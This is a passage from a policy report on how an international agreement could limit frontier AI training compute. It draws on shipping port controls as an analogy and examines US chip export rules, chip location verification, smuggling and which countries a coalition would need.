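If an inspector finds a clear danger to safety, health or the environment, the ship generally can't leave until the problem is fixed, except to go to a repair yard. The owner must pay for the inspection before the authorities release the ship, and loses income every day it sits in port. Ships with a grey-listed or black-listed flag can also lose access to ports across the region after a third detention within two or three years. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second lasts twelve, and later ones can become permanent. The Paris MoU's *M/V "CEYO"* (2026) describes a Tanzanian-flagged ship that Dutch authorities detained in Amsterdam in November 2025. It was the ship's third detention in the region in 24 months,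 so every member would refuse it entry.

In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). It also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. These are the records of some of the best-known open registries and some of the worst performers for 2023 to 2025:

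| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, so a country can sell its flag to foreigners without accepting dangerous ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry association, also gives the five largest open registries good marks. Shipowners pay for a flag partly because it lets them trade without trouble, so a registry whose ships keep getting detained is worth less to them.

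Panama shows how this can change a registry's behaviour. Lloyd's List reported that Panama's authorities found that more than 70% of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025 involved bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old. Panama then set age limits for ships joining its registry. It was on the Paris grey list at the time and moved to the white list in the next annual report. The age limits probably don't explain all of that improvement, since the list covers three years of inspections.

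Countries in other regions also inspect many ships. Members of the corresponding agreement for Asia and the Pacific inspected 19,980 ships in 2025, many more than once, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. They detained ships 1,255 times, up from 526 in 2021, according to a study by safety equipment makers reported by LMITAC (2026). The United States detained 0.85% of the ships it examined, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026).

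The share of Paris inspections that end in detention rose in both 2024 and 2025, from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025. Ships may be getting worse, or inspectors may be choosing them better or being stricter. The annual report found no single type of fault that explains the increase.

### Ships that avoid the ports

Port inspections don't cover ships that never enter a member's port. Sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil have made it profitable to avoid those ports. The tankers that carry this oil are known as the shadow fleet. They are often old, and their owners are hard to identify. The fleet grew to more than 2,100 ships in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the maritime data company Windward published in Riviera.

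A shadow-fleet tanker can load and unload in countries that don't enforce the sanctions. On the way it may pass close to the coasts of countries that do, but international law gives foreign ships a right of passage. In May 2026 the Paris MoU (2026), a port-inspection agreement, acknowledged the "inherent limitations" of inspections against ships that intentionally avoid its members' ports. It had suspended Russia in May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

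Some ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. Their owners forge registration papers or buy them from a fraudulent registry, which falsely claims to act for a country. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, counted 529 ships falsely flying the flags of nearly 40 countries between April 2025 and April 2026, The Maritime Executive reported. According to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*, 356 of them had no classification society, a private body that checks whether a ship's hull and machinery are sound.

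False flags became more attractive partly because enforcement made legitimate flags harder to get. Panama removed shadow-fleet ships from its registry, and other registries came under pressure to do the same. An owner who can't get a respectable flag can try a less careful country and, if that fails, use a forged document. In April 2026 the IMO approved new guidelines to make registries check ships and owners more thoroughly, but these do little about registries that don't legally exist.

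The shadow fleet is about 3% of the roughly 62,000 merchant ships over 1,000 gross tons. For an agreement on safety at sea, a system that covers most of the other 97% is a success, even though one old tanker can cause a terrible spill. The same system looks less successful at stopping sanctioned oil, because the shadow fleet exists to carry it. A compute agreement could have the same problem if the few data centres outside it were the ones doing the forbidden training.

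### What a training run still needs from members

Outsiders had to follow these rules when they needed something members controlled. Foreign banks wanted American investments, multinationals had staff and buildings in member countries, and shipowners wanted to use European ports. Those who could manage without these things mostly escaped the rules. A coalition would therefore have to work out what a developer training AI models in a non-member country still needs from members, and when.

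The company that rents out the chips is the closest equivalent to a bank. It knows who its customers are, how many chips each one uses and for how long. Members could require foreign data-centre operators to report any customer whose total compute use approaches the threshold, and withhold payments or chip supplies from operators that refuse. Like FATCA, this would work best on operators with many customers, because protecting one customer would put a large business at risk, and it would work badly on operators that exist mainly to serve a single developer.

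A developer could also split a training run among several operators, or rent through shell companies. Reports would then have to identify the real customer, and someone would have to combine the reports, as tax offices do under the Common Reporting Standard. A bank knows exactly how much money is in an account, while a data-centre operator may know how many chip-hours it sold but not what the customer did with them.

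The minimum tax suggests a way to reach developers that keep their headquarters in a member country. Members could treat every run by a company's foreign subsidiaries, or on chips it rents abroad, as if the company had done it at home. If the company moved its headquarters to a non-member, any member where it still had offices or large investments could penalize it instead. To escape, a company would have to move nearly everything, including researchers who may not want to go. But a powerful home government could demand an exemption, and the American tax deal shows it might get one.

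Countries can enforce shipping rules when a ship arrives in port, and members of a compute agreement could enforce theirs when a developer sells a model. A developer that wants paying customers in member countries needs continuing access to those markets, so members could refuse models from developers that can't show how they trained them. This import ban would give commercial developers a reason to follow the rules, but it would matter much less to a government that wanted a model for its own army or research laboratories. Port checks have a similar gap, because they don't reach a tanker that sails only between non-member ports.

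A ban after training also comes too late to contain the model. A port can take a ship out of service by detaining it, but a model's weights can be copied. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and would take about 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy doesn't have to go through a member's territory, and if customs officers seized one drive, every other copy would still work.

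Delay also helps a holdout more in AI than in shipping or tax. A shipowner has to keep a ship acceptable to ports for decades, so the next port can still catch a ship that has missed a few inspections. Tax offices can collect unpaid tax years later, with interest. But an AI developer may need its chips for only a few months, and the coalition can't undo the training afterwards.

A data centre is harder to move than a bank deposit. A new one can take a year or more to build, so at first developers could move only to sites with spare capacity. Members could watch those sites and the large construction projects while they negotiated. But to stop a forbidden training run, they would have to act before it finished, and the supply of chips is what they could most plausibly still control by then.

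## Can the rules follow the chip instead of the territory?

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre, and most of them are in countries that could plausibly join a coalition. Those countries could require the companies to sell chips only to buyers who accept certain conditions, wherever the buyers are. A holdout that wanted the chips would then have to follow part of the agreement without signing it. The United States already controls AI chips in this way for its own purposes, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

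### Who makes an AI chip

Almost all advanced AI chips made outside China depend on the companies in this table.

| Step | What happens | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia leads; Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips | United States |
| Fabrication | A factory prints the circuits on silicon | TSMC, with roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan |
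| Memory | Stacks of fast memory feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with nearly all of the supply | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography | Machines project the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only seller | Netherlands |

American and Japanese companies make many of the other machines in a chip factory. The countries also depend on one another. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, use a light source developed in San Diego, which gives the US government some say over where the Dutch company sells them. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, it coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

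A chip has to go through every step in the supply chain, so a government that controls one step can attach conditions to nearly all advanced chips. How soon a refusal would take effect depends on the step. A data centre would be affected immediately if Nvidia stopped deliveries, but if ASML stopped selling machines, factories that already had them could keep making chips for years, as long as they could get spare parts and repairs. Control over machines therefore mostly prevents new countries from starting to make advanced chips, while control over finished chips affects the countries that buy them.

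### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export laws usually cover goods that leave a country's own territory. The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers that rule. The version for AI chips, in BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, has two tests. First, the item must be of a listed kind and made in a listed way, for example in a factory whose main equipment comes from American technology. Second, it must be going to a place that the rule covers.

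Suppose a Brazilian company designs an AI chip, has it made in Taiwan and sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. Although no American company is a party to the sale, the chip falls under American export law because the Taiwanese factory uses American machines. Shipping it to Malaysia has required a US licence since November 2026. The factory has good reason to comply, because it will need more American machines, parts and software.

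BIS has since withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this part's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS has also used the method against particular customers. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive controlled goods. Any foundry making chips for them then needed an American licence before delivery, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

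A licence can also impose duties on the buyer after the sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) announced in January that the agency would consider some chip sales to China case by case, including sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese importer has to check its customers' identities and, if it rents out computing power, keep banned organisations from using it.

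This works much like nuclear safeguards on a single imported reactor, since the buyer accepts obligations only for the goods it imports. If the buyer breaks those obligations, BIS can refuse it further licences or put it on the Entity List. The threat is strongest against a company that expects to need new chips every year or two.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would turn controls of this kind into a treaty, under which an International AI Agency would certify each importing country's regulation of frontier AI.

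Under the proposed regulation, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model's weights from theft, and share safety test results. Governments would also receive reports on large data centres and on large computing jobs that foreign customers run there. Belfield expects these duties to become stricter as AI becomes more capable, so developers might eventually have to ask a regulator for approval instead of just notifying it.

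Chip controls would develop in four phases. The chip-making countries would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. They would then track each change of ownership and check a random sample of chips. Later they would add security features to the chips, and finally they would use the system to support the international agency's monitoring. Most of this could begin before any treaty, because chipmakers already know who buys their chips.

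A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a similar bargain. States would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining the other two commitments. The commentary compares the role of chips to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements.

Under Belfield's design, chip-making countries use chip sales to secure regulation inside the buyer's territory, which they could not otherwise demand. But a country could import a large number of chips and then let its regulation lapse. Members would know from the registry how many chips it had and could stop further deliveries, but the chips already delivered would keep working. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of compute, and acknowledges that the case for the agreement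 would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

### Renting chips that a company can't buy

For most of the time that the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries, such as Singapore or Malaysia. The law covered the physical chips, and those stayed where they were. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling access to computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

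BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, restated that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could become a customer of a Malaysian data centre that had bought them.

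Companies built data centres to meet this demand. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Until the November rule, it was not illegal for such sites to supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Singaporean and American authorities are still investigating Megaspeed and other companies for possible violations of their laws. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current assertions about the legal status of some earlier arrangements "contestable", so the companies involved may dispute parts of this history.

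Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. This shows that a few years of restrictions on purchases were enough to create a business in offshore capacity, which is the kind of leakage a compute agreement would face. The evidence does not show how much of the rented capacity went to training rather than to running finished models.

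### What the November 2026 rule covers

On November 19, 2026, the United States brought this kind of renting under its export controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not ASI.

The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre with advanced AI chips if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Indirect access counts too, so a data centre can't avoid the rule by renting to a middleman. Exporters, foundries and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

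BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 39 days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take more than ten years.

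Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if their operators link them to share work. Counting them together makes it harder to split a training run among sites that each stay below the limit, since the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run. Experiments are less affected because a developer can divide them into separate small jobs.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they may lose access to future exports. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

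A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there are unusually likely to reach companies that aren't allowed to have them. But American companies don't need this licence if the exporter files reports, which must be monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

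| Case | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| Chips for a Norwegian data centre that will rent the equivalent of 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes, because of the customer |
| The same data centre, renting the equivalent of 500 H100s | No |
| A data centre that runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No, because such systems are exempt |
| Chips for a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the location |
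| Chips for an American company's data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter has to report them |
| A Canadian developer renting 100,000 chips in Canada for frontier training | No |

The Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't give the evidence against each of the five countries. The four in South-East Asia are easy to connect with the rental business, and Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, although companies have announced large data centres there.

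BIS also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require licences for more of their chips or downgrade their status in the export control system. A host government would therefore risk losing chips for its whole economy to protect a few data centres with Chinese customers.

### How host countries reacted

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore signed anything, but both responded within days. Malaysia said its data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Malaysian government was already considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips before BIS published the rule, 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies. They also promised to act against companies that break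 Singapore's own laws, and said they did not condone firms using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

This is encouraging for origin-based coverage of hosts. A host's business depends on a steady supply of new chips, so the countries that control the supply can ask for a lot. If Malaysia does pass an oversight law, the American controls will have led to a form of territorial regulation there without a negotiated agreement.

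But governments that promise compliance still have to find out who the customers are. Garekar notes that data centres in Singapore will have to check whether their clients are shell companies or subsidiaries of parent companies in the listed countries. BIS set the first deadline for February 2027, so in early December 2026 it was too soon to know how many Chinese customers would leave, get licences or hide their ownership.

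### How to find out where a chip is

A rule that follows the chip is difficult to enforce if nobody knows where the chip is. Officials usually rely on trade data, tips, intelligence and site visits to find out. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. Several proposals would therefore require regular evidence of each chip's location, which is called location verification.

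The simplest evidence is a statement from the company that owns the chips, perhaps with photographs, a video call or data from the software that manages its servers. Nvidia announced such software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Such statements are easy to provide, but a dishonest owner can make a false one.

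Inspectors can visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the sales records. If 5% of the chips on the list are missing, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. Most of the cost comes from sending people to sites in many countries, often enough that a chip removed soon after a visit won't go unnoticed for long.

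Signal timing can limit where a chip could be without anyone travelling to it. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

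The method relies on timing, because a chip can delay its answer but can't make the signal travel faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing as harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though much less precise, and recommends combining it with a chip registry. A slow network can make the result useless, because delay widens the area where the chip could be. If a server in Singapore receives an answer after 30 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 km, which includes both Malaysia and southern China.

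In 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared physical inspections, inspections in which owners mail in their chips, video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing, one of the electronic methods, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

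CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, but the simulations were not tested against a trial on real chips. Feldgoise also says that signal timing has serious limitations, and recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

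In CSET's view, location verification gives investigators leads and makes smuggling more expensive. It can't prevent smuggling, and nobody can know how much it would deter. If a chip stops responding to location checks, the authorities learn that something may be wrong, but they still have to find the chip. If it is in a holdout whose government won't let them in, they may be able to do little except block further sales to its owner.

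### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The final text was expected in December. According to Newsroom America, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill.

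The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after the law takes effect to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports, according to the committee's text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The mechanism would have to help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose signal timing, on-site audits or one of a few other options. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. She also thinks the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing. Commerce could fix both problems in its regulations, because the bill sets only maximum times and doesn't forbid surprise visits.

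The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Avellar co-wrote, lists methods that governments could introduce in about a year. That list and CSET's assessment make the claim of infeasibility look doubtful for coarse checks on new chips, though continuous tracking of every chip would be much harder.

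Nvidia also says that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that nobody may read the bill as requiring such features. That reply seems adequate for signal timing, which only needs the chip to return a signed answer. But a coalition that wanted to stop a forbidden training run remotely would need something close to a kill switch, which would give foreign buyers a much better reason to object.

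*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls in chips can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether the world would still trust American technology. Some buyers might prefer a less capable chip that doesn't report to servers chosen by the US government. An international registry run by several countries might worry them less, although the government of the country where the chip is used could still object to losing control of the data.

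### Chips that are already out of reach

Members have less control over chips they have already sold. Most of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted would probably still be working two years into an agreement. A registry started today would miss them unless owners registered them voluntarily or sellers had kept good records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* devotes an appendix to ways of finding existing chips and bringing them under monitoring.

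The November rule applies to old chips when their use changes, and most owners have a reason to obey it because they want to buy newer chips. An owner that needed its chips for only one more training run would have less reason to obey.

Smuggling adds to the number of chips outside control. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a figure of 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, for 2024 alone. These numbers are uncertain because nobody can count undetected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate the rest.

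If the 450,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they would be less than 3% of Stanford HAI's world total. A tenth of them in one cluster could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. Losing 3% may be tolerable for a government that wants to keep a rival's AI industry smaller than its own, but it is much more serious for an agreement that forbids all large training runs. After two years of algorithmic progress, as few as 3,600 H100s might be enough for a holdout, less than 1% of the chips in the smuggling estimate.

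A small holdout might find it harder than China to attract smugglers, since it has fewer companies willing to pay for illegal chips. But it would need far fewer chips, and a shipment of a few thousand is easier to miss.

Origin-based rules have the least effect on chips that a country designs and makes with its own technology. Members have no sales records for these chips and no deliveries to withhold. China is the main country in this position, and its factories could also supply other holdouts.

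### Knowing where a chip is and what it computes

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in a Singaporean data centre could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification would give the same result in both cases if the chip responded to checks on time and was where its owner said it would be. It would not have revealed the legal rental business in South-East Asia either, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

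The November rule also takes into account who uses the chips. The data centre's contracts, payments and user accounts can help identify them. Finding out what a customer does with the chips requires different evidence, and the exemption for recommendation systems already makes that necessary. A Chinese online shop is allowed to use thousands of chips abroad to recommend products, but not to train a language model. The data centre's operator has to tell the two uses apart or trust what the customer says.

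Belfield mentions a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be doing unreported work. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use without seeing the customer's data, but they don't learn what it is computing. Compute accounting could show that, but only if the operator cooperates.

Members could make that cooperation a condition of sale. A host that wanted new chips might agree, but a rival that wanted them for its own secret projects would probably refuse, and might prefer to use fewer or worse chips. Conditions of sale can therefore do more to keep a host from becoming a site for forbidden training than to stop a government determined to train a model itself.

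### Could controls made for national advantage serve a safety agreement?

BIS (2026) said when it announced the November rule that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten American security. The United States did not design these controls to prevent dangerous AI in general. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

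Because of this purpose, the limit on rented compute depends on the customer's nationality, not on the size or danger of the training run. The Canadian developer in the table can rent 100,000 chips without a licence, and an American company in Malaysia only has to appear in a report. A safety agreement would have to treat both like the Chinese subsidiary, or it would only move dangerous training to companies whose nationality exempts them from the limit.

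The controls also change with American politics. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the next administration announced in May that it would drop the rule after protests from companies and allied governments. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for H200 sales to China, and ten months later it restricted what Chinese companies could rent elsewhere. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, without appearing to weaken China's effort to replace American chips. A safety agreement that relied on American export policy could lose its main means of enforcement after an election or a trade deal.

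Even so, much of the existing system would be useful to a coalition. Exporters already classify chips by performance, trace the ultimate owners of their customers and apply for licences. Cloud companies are learning to add up how much compute a customer uses across linked sites. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, new chips will also come with some way to check their location. Belfield's agreement would need all of these measures, and building them from nothing would take years.

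The main changes would be to make the licence depend on whether the buyer's country had certified regulation, apply the compute limit to customers of every nationality, and send the reports to an international agency as well as to Washington. The US government could make the first two changes in its own regulations without waiting for a treaty. But American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute, would then need permission for training runs that they can now start without it.

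## Which countries have to be inside?

US controls cover most of the world's AI chips, but not those China makes for itself. An agreement built on those controls would therefore start without China. MIRI's draft includes both the United States and China from the first day, while the middle-power proposal starts with neither. The compute shares in the table are MUFG's estimates.

| Members | Frontier AI compute inside | Chip supply inside | Main holdouts |
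|---|---|---|---|
| The US and its chip-making allies | Somewhat over 75% | Nearly everything outside China | China |
| The US and China | About 90% | American designs and China's own industry, but not Taiwan's factories or Dutch machines | Third countries with large clusters, such as France |
| Middle powers without either | 10% at most | Depends on which suppliers join | The US and China |

### The United States and its allies, with China outside

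This coalition could control the supply of new chips to hosts and limit its own companies, which do most of the world's frontier training. China is the hard case because its largest AI chip developer, Huawei, designs the Ascend series, and another Chinese company, SMIC, manufactures it.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei will therefore produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The Institute for Progress, as cited by the Hudson Institute, gives a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American output.

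The main reason is that SMIC can't fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips, lower-precision arithmetic and systems that link 8,192 chips. It also plans to start stacking circuits on top of each other in 2030. Even so, Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

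That is a large gap in a commercial race, but the number of FLOP a training run needs doesn't depend on how many chips Nvidia sells. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 750,000 H100s. Those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in four days if they ran in a single cluster at 40% utilization. By the Institute for Progress figures, the same run would take one to three weeks.

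Huawei's chips are spread over many sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Vapour over a cooling tower and signs of moving fans suggested that the site was running. Using estimates of Huawei's sales, they calculated that the three buildings in operation probably held about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

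Even so, Horinger could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 36 days, and it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for its capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the 10^26 FLOP run might take anywhere from 20 to 80 days. Their work also shows what outsiders can learn without the host's consent.

According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But serving a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't establish that a company could train a frontier model on Ascend chips alone.

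### Do export controls slow China or push it to make its own chips?

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls work. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It argues that Huawei isn't a rising competitor because the company has found no way around the controls.

The opposing argument is that controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, and give the Chinese government a reason to pay for a complete domestic supply chain. Weak demand for Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies may buy under licence, is some evidence for this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should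 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought they were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies hold back even when they are allowed to buy, loosening the controls now would do little to reverse the push for self-sufficiency.

Both sides can be right, since the controls may leave China with less compute while raising the share it makes at home. That share would matter to a coalition because Nvidia keeps records of the chips it sells, while no member has such records for Ascend chips. Still, the quantities favour the controls for now. Estimates of the American advantage in total compute range from five to one, on MUFG's figures, to nine to one, in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The gap in new production is much wider, so if China could neither import nor smuggle chips, it would fall further behind in relative terms, though its own stock would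 keep growing.

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind, because its real advantage is its compute, not a lead of a few months in research. That may well hold for a modest slowdown. But under a halt, members couldn't use their extra chips for frontier training, so the advantage would not stop China from catching up. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accordingly makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American pause. A coalition of the United States and its allies could therefore hold China back while its members continued training, but it would have trouble getting those members to stop.

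### Why MIRI makes the two superpowers founders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the United States and China the first seats on an Executive Council that would govern the agreement. Most frontier development happens in these two countries, and MIRI thinks a halt fails if only the cautious parties stop. A small council can also change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Because the two countries don't trust each other, each may use its own intelligence services, as well as the common system, to check the other's compliance.

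*The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) explains why such rivals might cooperate, comparing the agreement to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Churchill allied with Stalin, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI finds it plausible that one superpower would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other would have enough doubt to hesitate.

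The comparison is weaker than the list of examples suggests. The list includes only alliances that formed, so it doesn't show how often rivals faced a common danger and failed to unite. The allies could also see their enemy, while MIRI accepts that people may find the danger from AI unclear. The longest alliance on the list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

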